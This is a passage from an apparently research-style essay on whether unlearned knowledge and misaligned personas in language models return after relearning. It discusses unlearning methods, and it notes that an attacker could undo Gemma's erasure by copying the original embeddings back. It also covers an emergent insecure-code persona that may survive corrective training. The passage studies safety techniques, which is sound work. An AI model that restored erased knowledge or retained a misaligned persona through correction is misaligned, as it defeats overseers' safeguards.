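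Some of the resistance to relearning may come from suppression. Suslik and colleagues tried subtracting up to 200 times the topic's estimated share of each embedding, and found that subtracting more than the full share often worked better. Damage may also contribute. Prompts containing words closely tied to an erased topic were more likely to get incoherent answers, and a model that handles "Hogwarts" badly may struggle to learn from a paragraph about it.

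A weaker return doesn't necessarily mean erasure, and Gemma is the clearest example. It uses the same embedding table to read and write tokens, and Suslik and colleagues edited only the reading side. EMBER still lowered accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% with RMU and from 55% to 42% with CRISP. But the original embeddings remained in the model, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could undo that part of the erasure by copying them back.

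### From facts and rules to a persona

Savings were about 14% in the speech models and about 18% in Zhou's model. For a persona that appears after a few dozen steps, savings that small could easily be lost in the noise of a single comparison.

Unlike a secret, a persona may already be present in the control. A fresh network has never been trained on the secret, and the French-only speech model has never been trained on German, so any head start over these controls must come from the earlier training. If a fresh language model already has the misaligned persona, savings would measure only how much easier it has become to shift the weight towards that persona.

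The deleted grammar rules are a closer match, because the network knew them all along and only changed how often it used them. But that experiment suppressed and restored the rules only once. Misalignment research adds another round: a model that already suppresses the persona learns to show it, is corrected, and is then trained on the harmful data again. Researchers could test this with the same grammar by suppressing and restoring the rules twice and checking whether the second return is faster than the first. Examining the network's representation of the rules at each stage would show whether the speed reflected anything that had survived suppression.

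The finding that unrelated text does not revive a secret applies less well to personas, so it offers little reassurance about them. A secret has one correct form, which background text is very unlikely to contain by chance. A persona has no fixed wording, and any text that makes one character more probable than another could make it slightly stronger or weaker. The test by He and colleagues, in which 6,000 reasoning problems did not bring back the insecure-code persona, is more relevant.

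It is also unclear whether long corrective training would gradually remove a persona, as it did the French. The French faded because the model didn't need it to predict English text. Ordinary text contains many liars, villains and examples of bad advice, so a model that keeps training on varied data keeps using its representation of such characters. That representation might fade if the corrective training consisted only of helpful answers.

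Memories of the same kind can differ depending on when a model acquired them. Rupa and Andy trained a probe on passages that Pythia-70M, a small open model, had memorised in pretraining. The probe recognised other such passages, but at almost every layer it did no better than chance on a new secret that the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning. Most of the controlled evidence on relearning concerns material that researchers taught on purpose. A persona that formed in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only made more prominent, may leave a different kind of trace.
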